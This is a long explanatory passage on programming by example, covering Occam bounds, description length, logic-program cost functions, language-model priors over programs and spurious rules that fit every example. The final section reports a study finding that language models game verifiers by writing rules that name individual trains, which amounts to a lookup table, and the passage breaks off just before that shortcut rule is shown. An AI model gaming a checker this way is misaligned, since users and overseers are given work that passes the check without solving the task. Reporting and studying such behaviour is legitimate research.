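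Minimum description length can also select a program that gets some examples wrong. Suppose the outputs are ten six-letter surnames, one of them mistyped as "Turign". The rule takes 40 bits, identifying the odd row takes log2(10) ≈ 3.3 bits, and spelling out its output takes 30. The total is about 73 bits, compared with 300 for storing all ten outputs, so the typo is recorded as an exception. This is useful when people make typing errors. But if the odd row held "van Gogh", the same arithmetic would treat a legitimate surname as an exception, and the program would drop the "van" from later surnames of that kind. Flash Fill and similar systems avoid this by accepting only programs that match every example.

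Bits also translate into probabilities. In a *prefix code*, no codeword is the beginning of another, and the lengths then satisfy the Kraft inequality:

Σ 2^(−L(h)) ≤ 1, summed over all programs h

So 2^(−L(h)) can serve as a prior, which gives a 40-bit program a probability of about one in a trillion. Among the consistent programs, the shortest is the most probable under this prior. Preferring the shortest program therefore ranks programs like the methods in the previous section, except that the weights come from a notation instead of solved tasks.

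### How many examples a guarantee takes

The theorem comes from Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues (1987), in *Occam's razor*. They showed that an algorithm is a successful learner, in a precise statistical sense, if, given any set of observations, it can quickly find a nearly minimal hypothesis that fits them. They did not require the smallest hypothesis because finding it can be computationally intractable, even for simple logical formulas (*Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, 2023).

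The version for prefix codes has a short derivation. It assumes that the example inputs come independently from one fixed distribution, and that the user gives the right output for each. The error of a program is the probability that it gives the wrong output for a new input from the same distribution.

A program whose error is greater than ε gets one random example right with probability less than 1 − ε, and gets m of them right with probability less than (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). This bound applies to a program chosen before seeing the examples, but the system chooses afterwards, from a large set in which some bad program may have fit the examples by chance. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) accounts for this by adding up the probabilities for all the bad programs. If the set contains |H| programs, the probability that any bad one gets all m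 examples right is at most |H|(1 − ε)^m. Since log2 |H| bits are enough to name any program in the set, the programs in a small set can have short names.

The prefix code makes it possible to treat short and long programs differently. Give a program of L bits its own error threshold:

ε = (L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / m

With this ε, e^(−εm) works out to δ · 2^(−L). This is the most that any one program can contribute to the probability of a bad survivor. Summed over all programs, the contributions come to at most δ, by the Kraft inequality. So with probability at least 1 − δ, every consistent program of L bits satisfies

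error ≤ (L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / m

For the 40-bit rule and δ = 0.05, the numerator is 27.7 + 3.0 = 30.7. Getting the bound down to 5% takes 615 examples, and each extra bit of program length adds about 14 more. With two examples the bound is 15.4, which excludes nothing because an error rate can't exceed 1. The bound falls below 1 only at the 31st example.

Shorter programs would not strengthen the guarantee much. Suppose someone wrote down a single program before seeing any data, so the bound needed no correction for choosing among programs. A program that is wrong on three quarters of all inputs still gets two random examples right one time in sixteen. That is more than 5%, so two examples cannot rule out an error rate of 75% at this level of confidence. When Singh and Gulwani's ranking found the right program from one example, it did so because the tasks resembled earlier ones, and no bound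 of this kind could have guaranteed that result.

### The rows that the bound covers

Even 615 examples give a guarantee only for inputs drawn in the same way as the examples. *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms* states that the samples must be free of noise, independent and identically distributed. Spreadsheet users don't reliably meet any of these conditions. They fill in the top row first, and the column may be in alphabetical order or grouped by office. If 615 random names from the London office all have two words, the bound applies only to names from that office. When the company opens a branch in Madrid, where most people use two surnames, "the second word" and "the last word" will often give different results, and the bound won't apply to either program on those names.

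The bound also limits only the average error. In a column of 10,000 names, a 5% error rate means 500 wrong rows, which could be scattered or could be every person whose surname begins with "de la". A user who checked twenty rows at random would have about a 36% chance of seeing no errors (0.95^20).

### Shortest in which language?

The derivation used the lengths L only to divide the total failure probability δ among the programs, so any other prefix code would have worked. One program from the first section returns the last word of short names and "banana" for names of three or more words. We can define a new code in which this program is the single bit 0 and every other program is a 1 followed by its old codeword. The banana program is now the shortest in the language, and every other program is only one bit longer than before.

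The theorem holds for this language too. If the banana program fits 74 independent random examples, its error is below 5% with 95% confidence. "The last word", now 41 bits long, would need 629 examples for the same guarantee. If 74 random names all have fewer than three words, longer names are probably rare in that column, so the banana program would make few mistakes there. The theorem does require the designer to fix the code before seeing the examples. Otherwise the designer could wait for the data, give the one-bit codeword to a program that stores the examples, and claim a guarantee for it.

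By the same reasoning, the theorem also supports a learned ranking. If the ranking assigns probabilities to programs, −log2 of a program's probability replaces L, and a program that users often want gets a short codeword no matter how many symbols it contains.

For this reason it is hard to read the theorem as a proof of Occam's razor. *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs* (2010) objects to that reading, which it calls a common idea in machine learning. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) defends a qualified justification in which simplicity is a property of the whole class of hypotheses that a learner considers. It measures simplicity by the VC dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible yes-or-no pattern. On this account, a learner has reason to start with a restricted class, but the theory gives no reason to prefer the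 shorter of two programs within it.

A well-known result from the 1960s seems to offer a way out. The *invariance theorem* concerns general-purpose programming languages, meaning those that can express any computation. Let K_A(x) be the length of the shortest program in language A that outputs x. This is the Kolmogorov complexity of x relative to A. For any two such languages A and B there is a constant c with

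K_A(x) ≤ K_B(x) + c, for every x

The constant is the length of an interpreter for B written in A. Putting this interpreter in front of a short program in B gives a program that runs in A. For very long x, the constant is negligible, so the choice of language hardly matters. *Sharpening Occam's Razor* uses Kolmogorov complexity to state a version of the Occam theorem that does not depend on how the hypotheses are written.

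The constant is enormous compared with programs as small as those in a spreadsheet. An interpreter of one kilobyte is 8,000 bits, two hundred times the length of the 40-bit rule. Adding 8,000 bits to L in the bound raises the number of examples needed for 5% error from 615 to over 110,000. Even if complexities in two languages differ by no more than c, the shorter of two short programs in one language can easily be the longer in the other. The theorem also does not apply to most domain-specific languages, because nobody can write a general interpreter in a language that only cuts and joins strings.

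The philosopher Nelson Goodman had already made a related point without computers. Call an object *grue* if it is green and examined before a certain future date, or blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" therefore fit the same observations, but they imply different colors for emeralds not examined before that date.

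Whether "grue" is more complicated than "green" depends on which words are basic. If "green" and "blue" are basic, the definition of "grue" has to mention a date. But someone could grow up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" (blue if examined before the date, green otherwise) as basic words. They would have to define "green" as grue if examined before the date and bleen otherwise, so for them "green" is the word that mentions a date. Each side's hypothesis is shorter in its own vocabulary, so we can't tell which vocabulary is right by counting symbols.

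Goodman's own answer was that "green" is better *entrenched*, meaning that people have used it in many successful predictions and nobody has used "grue". The designers of Flash Fill's language did something similar when they chose operators to suit the tasks on help forums. Once a language has an operator for words, a program that extracts the last word is short. A program's length then reflects past use, much as the learned weights of a ranking do.

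### Two versions of the razor

Hocquette and Cropper (2026), in *An Empirical Comparison of Cost Functions in Inductive Logic Programming*, recall Pedro Domingos's 1999 distinction between two principles, both called Occam's razor. The first is to choose the simpler of two hypotheses that will do equally well on new data, because simplicity is desirable in itself. The second is to choose the simpler of two hypotheses that do equally well on the training data, because it will probably do better on new data. Hocquette and Cropper call the first widely accepted and the second generally incorrect.

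Someone who has to check or maintain a program is right to prefer a short one, other things being equal. But "the second word" is as short and as easy to read as "the last word", and its brevity is not evidence that it returns the right surname.

The earlier evidence that Hocquette and Cropper review is mixed. Some of it concerns decision trees, which classify a case through a series of questions. Murphy and Pazzani found in 1993 that trees slightly larger than the smallest consistent one often predicted more accurately, but Esmeir and Markovitch found in 2007 that simpler trees generalized better. Zahálka and Železný argued in 2011 that overfitting depends on how many hypotheses a learner tries, not on how complex they are. That agrees with the derivation above, where |H| is the number of candidates and none of them has to be simple.

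### Seven ways to score a set of rules

In most older comparisons, the learners used simplicity to guide a search that stopped at the first acceptable hypothesis, so a bad result could have been caused by the search. Hocquette and Cropper avoided this problem by using Popper, a system that finds a hypothesis with the lowest possible cost in its search space. This let them change the cost function and keep everything else the same.

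Popper does *inductive logic programming*, which learns logical rules from positive examples (facts that the rules should imply) and negative examples (facts that they should not). *Inductive Logic Programming At 30* (Cropper and Dumančić, 2020) illustrates this with the task of finding the last letter of a word. A system given "machine" with "e", "learning" with "g" and "algorithm" with "m" can learn two rules: B is the last element of A if B is the first element of A and the rest of A is empty, and B is the last element of A if B is the last element of the rest of A. Both rules are easy to read, and together they work on words of any length.

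Hocquette and Cropper compared seven cost functions on over 1,000 tasks from 25 domains, including drug design, chess endgames, coloured-grid puzzles, and string tasks from online forums. Error counts wrong answers on the training examples and ignores the size of the hypothesis. ErrorSize also counts wrong answers but breaks ties in favour of the smaller hypothesis. Four others minimise either missed positives or false alarms first, then the other kind of mistake, with or without size as a tie-breaker. The last is a simple form of minimum description length, which adds the number of mistakes to the number of literals (the individual conditions and conclusions in the rules).

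No cost was best everywhere. These are the results for the three that did best overall, where ties allow more than one cost to rank first in a domain:

| Cost | Domains ranked first | Domains in the top three | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ErrorSize | 15 of 25 | 20 of 25 | 87% |
| Minimum description length | 10 of 25 | 15 of 25 | 83% |
| Error | 7 of 25 | 16 of 25 | 88% |

The comparison between Error and ErrorSize, which adds a preference for smaller hypotheses, is the closest test of whether a system should return the shortest consistent program or any consistent one. On average, the preference made almost no difference. It lowered accuracy by 4% on the Alzheimer's drug data and raised it by 1% on Zendo, a game in which players guess a secret rule. When the system minimized missed positives first, the preference lowered accuracy by 8% on NELL, a collection of sports facts that a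 program gathered from the web.

The gain from preferring small hypotheses was statistically significant on synthetic data sets but not on real-world ones. Hocquette and Cropper's plausible explanation is that people who construct artificial tasks tend to put simple rules in them. A preference for simple rules then does well because it matches the preference of the people who made the data. This is a reason to distrust benchmarks of invented puzzles as evidence for Occam's razor.

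The string tasks are the closest to Flash Fill. On these tasks, preferring the smaller hypothesis raised accuracy by 1% to 3%, depending on the main cost. Hocquette and Cropper attribute this gain to recursion, which allows compact rules that generalize well. Both the gain and the failure of the smallest-first ranking in Excel are consistent with the view that shortness helps when the language happens to make the wanted programs short.

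Minimum description length did significantly worse than the other cost functions with fewer than ten positive examples, and better than all of them with more than a hundred. The last-letter rules show why. Suppose the training data consist of five words with their correct last letters, and a few wrong pairs as negative examples. The correct rules have a total of 7, from seven literals and no mistakes. An empty program has a total of 5, from no literals and five mistakes. The lower total wins, so the learner learns nothing, just as storing "Turing" took less space than storing the rule. The correct rules have the lower total only once there are at least eight words.

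This also happened on a real data set about a university department, where ErrorSize found rules with five literals that covered five positive examples and two negative ones. Accepting them removes five mistakes but adds two mistakes and five literals, which raises the description-length cost, so they are rejected. Hocquette and Cropper note that their formula is only one possible encoding. It gives a mistake the same weight as a literal, whereas in a real code the length of each would depend on how many alternatives the code had to distinguish. The poor results with few examples are therefore partly due to this formula.

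### A more careful code

Sharma, Dumančić and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Logical Rules Using Minimum Message Length*, tried a more exact one. *Minimum message length* is a close relative of minimum description length that starts explicitly from probabilities. A sender transmits a hypothesis h and then the examples E, and the cost is the length of the whole message:

−log2 P(h) − log2 P(E given h)

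Minimizing this total is the same as maximizing P(h) · P(E given h), so the code lengths come from a prior and a likelihood.

In the paper's worked example, the system has to learn a set of whole numbers from 0 to 9. The positive examples are 2 and 5, and the negative example is 3. The candidate rule is "the number is prime", which wrongly includes 3. Naming the condition "prime" takes 2 bits, because that word accounts for a quarter of the background facts by the paper's count. (With the 14 facts the paper lists, rather than 16, the figure would be 1.8 bits.) Stating how reliable the rule is takes 6.5 bits, and stating how many examples fall under it takes 3.6.

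The message next identifies the three examples, which takes 2 bits because four numbers in the range are prime and there are four ways to choose three of them. Marking which are positive takes another 3.4 bits, bringing the whole message to 17.5 bits.

The simpler formula leaves out the bits needed to identify the examples. A rule that accepts every number would leave 120 ways to choose three examples out of ten, so identifying them would take 6.9 bits instead of 2. If the training data contain only positive examples, "accept everything" scores well under the simpler formula because it is very short and makes no mistakes. Including the bits needed to identify the examples penalizes this rule for being too general.

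Sharma and colleagues scored 10,000 random programs per task with both formulas and compared the best program under each. The results did not differ significantly on 30 standard tasks, with or without added noise. When they varied the size of the training set, the new formula did better at all eight sizes, with the largest gain, about 7 percentage points, from a single example. In a separate test with a proper search, it did better by 9 points when all the examples were positive and by 26 when all were negative.

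These gains carry over only partly to programming by example. A spreadsheet program returns one output for each input, so it cannot accept everything, and the penalty for generality matters less. The single-example result is more relevant. Sharma and colleagues repeated the comparison with a prior that treated all conditions as equally likely, and found that favouring the more general conditions improved results by 6.6 points with one example but made no significant difference with more. A well-chosen prior matters most when there is hardly any data, and Flash Fill users usually supply very little.

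### What a richer language costs

Because the language determines which programs are short, a designer might put everything useful into it to be safe. *Overfitting in Synthesis* (Padhi, Millstein and colleagues, 2019) measured how this affects systems that have a full specification. In each round, such a system proposes a program that fits its current examples, and an automatic prover checks the program against the specification. If the program is wrong, the prover returns a *counterexample*, an input on which the program fails, and the system adds it to the examples for the next round.

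Padhi and colleagues ran five such tools on 180 problems, trying each problem with six grammars. Each problem was to find a loop invariant, a statement that holds on every pass through a loop and is strong enough to prove that the code is correct. The simplest grammar allowed only equalities between two quantities, and the later ones added inequalities, then addition and subtraction, and eventually arbitrary integer arithmetic. With more expressive grammars, all five tools failed on problems that they could solve with a less expressive one. Adding multiplication by a constant made one of them, CVC4, fail to solve 21 such problems within the 30-minute limit.

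A richer grammar slows synthesis partly because a bigger space takes longer to search. To separate this effect from overfitting, Padhi and colleagues counted the rounds in one tool, LoopInvGen. In 67% of the cases where a richer grammar slowed the tool down, the number of rounds stayed the same, which suggests that the size of the search caused the slowdown. In 27%, the number went up, so the tool had proposed more programs that fitted the examples but were wrong.

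On one problem, LoopInvGen needed 19 rounds and a third of a second with inequalities alone. It needed 57 rounds when addition and subtraction were allowed, and 88 rounds and 68 seconds with full integer arithmetic. Along the way it proposed conditions such as "y = 1, or y = 0, or m < 1, or x²y > 1", which happened to fit the examples so far. It finally reached the same invariant it had found with the simpler grammar that allowed addition and subtraction.

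They also proved a *no-free-lunch theorem* for these systems. A small case conveys the idea. With four possible inputs and yes-or-no outputs there are 16 functions. A deterministic learner starts with one guess. There are eight possible counterexamples (four inputs, two outputs), and after any one of them the learner makes one further guess. It can therefore produce at most nine different functions from no more than one counterexample, and at least seven of the 16 are out of its reach, however helpfully the prover chooses. In general, with |X| inputs and |Y| outputs, some function is out of reach after m counterexamples whenever the grammar can express more than

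Σ |X|! · |Y|^i / (|X| − i)!, summed over i from 0 to m

functions. Another learner could find the missing function at once by trying it first, but it would miss others. A richer language increases the number of functions that somebody might want, and the learner's order of guessing decides which of them it finds quickly.

Padhi and colleagues' remedy was to search the smaller grammars first. Their method estimates the number of expressions of size n in a grammar with C symbols as C^n, and searches the sets of expressions with the smallest estimates first. The logarithm of C^n is n · log2 C, the number of bits needed to write n symbols chosen from C options. The method therefore tries programs in order of description length, where each symbol adds more bits if the grammar has more symbols. On the problems from a 2018 competition, it solved 117 in 429 seconds, while the version of LoopInvGen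 that had won the competition solved 115 in 2,191 seconds.

Padhi and colleagues note that their definition of overfitting does not apply to programming by example, where the examples are the whole specification and any program consistent with them meets it. Such a program can still generalize wrongly, but no prover can detect the mistake. They cite work by Inala and Singh, who also searched a sequence of increasingly rich languages and found that their system needed far fewer examples to reach programs that generalized well. Trying a simple language first can therefore help spreadsheet users too. But LoopInvGen recovered from dozens of wrong guesses because a prover caught each one automatically, whereas a spreadsheet user has to notice the wrong row and correct it.

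## Language models as a source of likely programs

A ranking function depends on a collection of solved tasks, and description length depends on a choice of language. A large language model, which is a neural network trained to predict how a text continues, can also serve as a prior over programs. After training on the huge amount of code that people have published, it gives high probability to the kinds of programs people write.

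Systems that use this prior usually put the user's examples in a prompt and have the model write many programs in a general-purpose language such as Python. They then run each program on the examples, discard those that fail, and return one of the rest.

For "Alan Turing" ↦ "Turing", the check discards a program that returns "Alan". It keeps both "the last word" and "the second word". If the model writes program h with probability p(h), and the system picks at random from the surviving samples, it returns a consistent program h with probability

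p(h) / Σ p(h′), summed over all consistent programs h′

Suppose 40% of the sampled programs take the last word, 10% take the second word, and the other half fail the check. The system then returns a last-word program 80% of the time and a second-word program 20% of the time, the same four-to-one ratio as before the check. More two-word names in the prompt might change what the model writes, but running the programs on those names can't distinguish these two.

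### Lists, spreadsheets and drawings

Li and Ellis (2024), in *Is Programming by Example solved by LLMs?*, tested this method on three kinds of task: functions on lists of numbers, Flash Fill-style text editing, and drawings made by a program that moves a pen. They converted each drawing into a grid of digits so the model could process it as text.

Models with only general training did poorly, so Li and Ellis further trained (fine-tuned) one of them, DeepSeekCoder, on tasks of each kind. Because no large collection of programs with matching examples existed, they started from a few dozen to a few hundred seed problems, had a language model write new programs and inputs in the same style, and ran the programs to get the outputs.

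The fine-tuned model solved 90% of the test drawings. It also solved 82% of the text-editing problems, while Flash Fill in Excel for Mac solved 33%. The model sampled a correct program for 88% of the text problems. So for about 6% of the text problems, the system had a correct program but returned a wrong one that also fit the examples. For the remaining 12%, the model never wrote a correct program.

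The model almost never succeeded on its first attempt. It needed tens or hundreds of samples, which took a few minutes per problem on a graphics processor. Li and Ellis tested three predictors of the number of samples needed: the size of the program, its description length under the prior (before the model is given the examples), and its description length after the model is given them. The last was the best predictor. It equals −log q, where q is the probability that the model writes that program in response to the examples. A program with probability q turns up about once in 1/q samples, so one with a description length of 10 bits needs about 1,000. Program size was a poor predictor. If the model had only been writing typical programs and relying on the check to find a match, the prior would have predicted the number of samples better, so the model was doing more than that.

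Results were worse on unfamiliar tasks. A smaller version of the model solved 76% of text problems when its seeds came from the same collection as the problems, but 59% when they came from a different, easier collection. Li and Ellis recovered some of the loss by running the model on the new problems, adding its successful programs to the seeds, and training again. This raised the success rate by about 10 percentage points or more in every domain. In the hardest test, where the model had trained on short drawing programs and had to write long ones, the retraining roughly tripled the number solved. But the gains came on drawings similar to those the model could already sometimes solve, and it never solved the very different ones.

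### A table of states

In one of Li and Ellis's examples, the user wants "NY" to become "New York", "CA" to become "California" and "AK" to become "Alaska". The model wrote a program containing a table of state abbreviations. A system that only cuts and joins strings can only get "Alaska" from "AK" by storing it, much as a program in the language without months could only add "ember" to "nov".

The shortest-program rule does badly here even in Python, because a table with three entries fits the three examples and is far shorter than a table with fifty. A language model can favor the longer table because people who write a table of states normally include all of them. A designer could add a state operator to a hand-made language, but would have to think of it in advance and do the same for currencies, chemical elements and airport codes. The language model gets such knowledge from its training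 text, so a few recognizable names or an unusual format can be enough to suggest what the user is doing.

The examples still don't determine whether the table should include "DC" or "PR". That depends on the model's tendencies, which are harder to examine than a list of weights. Li and Ellis point out that we can explain precisely why a traditional system solved one problem and not another, whereas a neural network's probabilities mostly leave us asking why the network assigned them.

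### Two hundred random examples

More recent models can find some difficult rules without fine-tuning. Singhal, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Priors for ERM over Programs*, start from the Occam bound in the previous section, under which a short program needs few random examples. ("ERM" is empirical risk minimization, or choosing the hypothesis with the fewest mistakes on the data.) Trying every program in order of length is infeasible because an alphabet of 128 characters gives about 10^21 strings of length ten. They instead use a language model to propose candidates.

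Singhal and colleagues set 13 tasks, each a yes-or-no question about a coded input. The questions include whether a 100-digit number is prime, whether a string is a palindrome, and whether ten unknown positions out of 100 contain an odd number of ones. Each task came with 200 labeled random examples. The model saw 100 of them and proposed up to five Python programs, and the system returned the program with the fewest mistakes on the other 100. The researchers then measured its accuracy on new inputs, using 10,000 for the program-writing method. Guessing would score about 50%.

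| Method | Tasks with 100% accuracy | Ten-position parity | Primality | Primality of the number plus 47 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Thinking writes programs, with tools | 10 of 13 | 100% | 100% | 80.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro writes programs, with tools | 8 of 13 | 100% | 100% | 68.1% |
| GPT-5-Thinking writes programs, without tools | 1 of 13 | 50.4% | 52.9% | 64.0% |
| GPT-5-Thinking gives answers directly, with tools | 0 of 13 | 79% | 62% | 56% |

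"Tools" means that the model can run code while it works. It can test a program, see where it fails and try another before submitting any, so the limit of five programs does not count all the attempts. In a published trace for primality, GPT-5-Thinking began with tests on the digits, moved on to remainders after division, and ended with the Miller–Rabin test, a standard method for large numbers. The gap between the first and third rows therefore suggests that much of the success came from searching with feedback, since the model's first guesses alone were seldom good enough.

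The reserved examples solve a problem that the prior would otherwise create. The Occam theorem requires a code fixed before anyone sees the data, and a model that has read the examples can favor programs that happen to fit them. Singhal and colleagues prove a guarantee that relies on the reserved examples instead. Let p be the probability that a proposed program has an error rate of at most ε. With k proposals and m reserved examples, where k is at least ln(δ/2) / ln(1 − p), the returned program satisfies, with probability at least 1 − δ,

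error ≤ ε + 2 √( ln(4k/δ) / (2m) )

For five proposals, 100 reserved examples and δ = 0.05, the second term is 0.35. The condition on k also requires p to be at least 0.52, so more than half the proposals must already be good. The experimental results were far better than this guarantee. For a new task, p is unknown because it depends on how well the task suits the model.

Two of the failures show how this prior differs from a preference for short programs. Adding 47 to a number before testing it takes only a few more characters of code, but GPT-5-Thinking's accuracy fell from 100% to 80.6%. Singhal and colleagues take the 80.6% as a sign that the method often finds real arithmetic structure. That is fair, since the other kinds of method did much worse, but the drop is still large for such a small addition. The other failure was on a task with labels generated by SHA-256, a standard function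 for scrambling data. A program for this task can be short because Python's library includes SHA-256, but every method scored close to chance because a model can't tell from the scrambled labels which program to write.

These tasks all differ considerably from a spreadsheet task. A program that is wrong on 5% of inputs has only about a 0.6% chance of getting all 100 reserved examples right (0.95^100), so few bad programs pass. The difficulty in these experiments is finding a good program at all, whereas in a spreadsheet it is choosing among the programs that fit.

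### Programs unlike the training data

Developers of commercial models rarely publish their training data, so it is hard to tell how unfamiliar a task is to one of these models. Voigt, Habeck and Giesen (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, avoided this problem by creating the training data themselves. They listed about 7 million arithmetic programs made from the variable x, the four basic operations, and functions such as sine and square root, with at most six operators each. They then trained small transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, on a million of these programs. Given 1,000 input-output pairs, a network had to write a program that matched all of them.

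To test how well networks handle programs with unfamiliar structure, Voigt and colleagues arranged programs in an abstract space, with similar structures close together. They trained the networks on programs from the central 80% and tested them on the outer 20%. The networks' first attempt was right 13.0% of the time, compared with 18.8% on unseen programs from the central region. With ten attempts, they still did worse on the outer programs (30.5% against 41.6%). When the researchers instead arranged the programs by the shape of their graphs, the networks scored 13.1% in both regions. The networks could produce unfamiliar behavior when the code for it resembled code they had trained on.

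The outer programs might also be harder in themselves, and this comparison can't separate difficulty from unfamiliarity. But the result agrees with Li and Ellis's finding on long drawing programs, and larger networks did not remove the gap. The choice of training programs also mattered. A network trained on a wide range of behaviors solved 30.5% of similar test problems and about 10% of the others, while one trained on programs varied in both behavior and structure solved about 19% on all three test sets. These networks had no general training and wrote no intermediate reasoning, so the percentages are weak evidence of how a large commercial model would perform. They do show that a learned prior that is strong on the kinds of program it was trained on can be weak just outside them.

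### When one of the examples is wrong

Requiring programs to match every example assumes that the examples are right. If one is wrong, the check rejects the intended program, however high a probability the model assigns it. In *Fixed-Set Robustness in Programming by Example*, Si and Zhang (2026) studied how much damage a deliberately altered example can do. Most of their experiments use a traditional string system that returns the program with the fewest mistakes and chooses the simplest one if there is a tie.

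In one illustration, a user maps "Ada Lovelace" to "Ada" and "Grace Hopper" to "Grace". If someone changes the second output to "Hopper", then "the first word" and "the second word" each fit one example, and the system may choose the wrong one. On eight tasks selected to be fragile, a single chosen edit made the system return a wrong program every time. Random typos made it return a wrong program in 10.3% of trials.

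The risk depends largely on how many examples the intended program and a rival disagree on. Si and Zhang call this number the margin. If the margin is one, changing that one example makes the rival fit every example. One edit was enough in all 30 generated tasks with a margin of one, and in none of those with a margin of two or three.

Public benchmark tasks were more robust. With three examples per task, one edit caused a failure in only 1 of 79 tasks, but two edits caused failures in all 79. With five examples, two edits caused no failures in the 66 tasks tested, but three caused failures in all of them. These figures cover only tasks that the system could solve before any edits, and only edits from a limited list.

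Si and Zhang also gave language models 20 tasks with a margin of one, asking for the output on a new input rather than a program. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered all 20 correctly with the original examples and none correctly after one edit to the examples. Si and Zhang treat this as a check on the scope of their findings, not a broad benchmark. The wrong answers are not clearly the models' mistake, because in a task with a margin of one, the edit leaves the rival as the program that fits every example. The models followed the evidence they had, but their prior gave no visible protection against a bad example.

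### Whether language models choose simple hypotheses

A language model trained on human code might have learned to prefer simplicity. Sun and Saparov (2025), in *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?*, tested seven models, including GPT-5.4 and o3, on logic puzzles written in ordinary sentences. Each puzzle describes a hierarchy of invented categories with some facts missing, and the model has to propose facts that explain a set of observations. Because the names are invented, the model can't rely on facts about real animals from its training data.

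Sun and Saparov illustrate their scoring with real animals. One answer consists of three statements: Fae is a tiger, all mammals are hairy, and all rodents are mammals. Another keeps the first two but lists rats and squirrels separately as mammals, and adds that all cats are hairy. Both answers explain every observation. The explanations use the first answer's three statements nine times in total, an average of three each, and the second answer's five statements ten times, an average of two each, so the second answer gets a quality score of 2/3.

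When a single fact was missing from the simplest trees, all the models scored above 80%, both for explaining the observations and for finding the simplest explanation. With several missing facts and one more level in the tree, accuracy fell below 50% for every model except GPT-4o. On the deepest trees, the models still explained all the observations at least 20% of the time but rarely found the simplest explanation. The stronger reasoning models did better, but the gap remained. One common error was to repeat an observation as its own explanation, which resembles a program that just stores the outputs.

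These puzzles are indirect evidence about code. Like other artificial tasks, they favor simplicity, because Sun and Saparov made the simplest answer the right one. In their example, the longer answer does not cover mice, and that caution might be sensible outside a puzzle.

Some evidence points the other way. In *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (2025), a language model writes programs that predict how people or software agents will act. The paper reports that shorter programs tended to predict more accurately in two test environments, even though the scoring gave no credit for brevity. This is a correlation, so brevity may not have caused the accuracy. Together with the poor results for program size in Li and Ellis's tests, it suggests that language models favor familiar programs, which are often short but don't have to be.

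### Counting rivals with a sample

A version space contains every program in the language that is consistent with the examples, so a system can check whether all of those programs agree on a given row. If the version space is empty, the language has no program for the task. A sample from a language model cannot establish either of these things. Li and Ellis note that a few thousand proposals could not cover a significant fraction of the possible programs.

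Suppose the model writes the intended program once in every thousand samples. The chance that it appears at least once in 100 samples is 1 − 0.999^100, or about 10%. In the other 90% of cases, the system can't return the intended program and may return another one that fits the examples.

A complete list of the programs consistent with the examples would not be much use in Python, because it would include infinitely many like the one that returns "banana" for long names. Flash Fill could keep a complete list only because its language was small, and that language had no table of states. Users need a list of the plausible rivals, and a sample of programs from a language model provides some of them. If the sampled programs disagree on a row, that row is worth asking the user about.

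Agreement is harder to interpret. If 100 consistent samples all give the same output for a row, we can be 95% confident that less than 3% of the model's consistent programs would give a different one. But that figure describes the programs the model tends to write, and the user may want one it hardly ever writes. Programmers who need a surname very often take the last word. A model that has learned this habit could write 100 programs that all return "Lovelace" for "Ada King Lovelace", even when the user is compiling family names and wants "King". A version space would still contain the program that takes the second word, however rarely anyone writes it.

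## Readable programs that fit every example and follow the wrong rule

Short, tidy code can fit every example and still be wrong. Suppose a user wants to add "_old" before the extension of some file names and gives two examples: "notes.txt" becomes "notes_old.txt", and "plans.txt" becomes "plans_old.txt". Each of the four Python expressions below fits both examples, but none is the intended program. The last two columns show what they return for "budget.csv" and "v1.2.txt", which the user wants to become "budget_old.csv" and "v1.2_old.txt".

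| What goes wrong | Program | "budget.csv" | "v1.2.txt" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored answers | `{"notes.txt": "notes_old.txt", "plans.txt": "plans_old.txt"}[name]` | error | error |
| Accidental feature | `name[:5] + "_old" + name[5:]` | "budge_oldt.csv" | "v1.2._oldtxt" |
| Right operation, wrong object | `name.replace(".", "_old.", 1)` | "budget_old.csv" | "v1_old.2.txt" |
| Missing case | `name.replace(".txt", "_old.txt")` | "budget.csv" | "v1.2_old.txt" |

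The lookup table contains no rule, so it can't handle any new file. The expression that inserts text after the fifth character fits only because "notes" and "plans" both have five letters. The expression that inserts "_old" before the first dot puts it in the wrong place when a name has more than one dot, because the extension starts at the last one. The expression that replaces ".txt" leaves names with other extensions unchanged.

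The first-dot program and the ".txt" program each handle one of the two new files correctly, so a user who checked only that file would accept a wrong program. The categories also overlap. A program often picks the wrong object because an accidental feature singles it out in the examples, and the "Do. Oliver" error came from an accidental match between two letters.

### The same mistakes in grid puzzles

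Much of the evidence about such rules comes from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles that François Chollet published in 2019. Each puzzle typically shows two to five pairs of colored grids. The solver must find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid.

*Neural networks for abstraction and reasoning* (2024) gives an extreme case of programs that store the answers. An algorithm that tried random Python code could in principle solve every ARC puzzle, because Python can express every rule, but many of the programs it found would just return the training answers.

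*Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) describes a puzzle whose answer is the color in the middle of the grid. Claude Sonnet 4's rule took the colors that appear least often and returned the one with the second-lowest code number. This rule relied on an accidental feature, but it matched every demonstration and gave the right answer on the test grid. In another puzzle, the rule is to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rule removed the two smallest objects, breaking ties by the color's code number. It also matched every demonstration, but it removed the wrong objects from the test grid.

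*Program Synthesis using Inductive Logic Programming for the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus* (2024) describes logic programs that handle two training examples with horizontal lines but fail on a test grid with vertical lines, a case missing from the examples. A program that moves a shape a fixed number of times has a similar defect, because a longer grid may need more moves.

Some examples make such mistakes more likely than others. *TF-Coder* (2020) describes a system that writes code for manipulating arrays of numbers. When people tried it on six problems, all the wrong programs that fit the examples came from just two of the problems. The outputs in those two problems had very few elements, all of which also appeared in the inputs, so many programs could produce them.

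### Rules that name the trains

Some language models write the equivalent of a lookup table even when told to find a general rule. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) studied this in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, using tasks about trains. Each task lists facts about the trains and their cars, and labels some trains eastbound and others westbound. The model has to write a short logical rule that covers every eastbound train and no westbound one, and it is told to capture the pattern in the trains' attributes.

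In a small illustration, train0 has a red car and goes east, while train1 has a blue car and goes west. A genuine rule is

eastbound(T) :- has_car(T, C), car_color(C, red).

This means that train T is eastbound if it has a car C and C is red. The shortcut is

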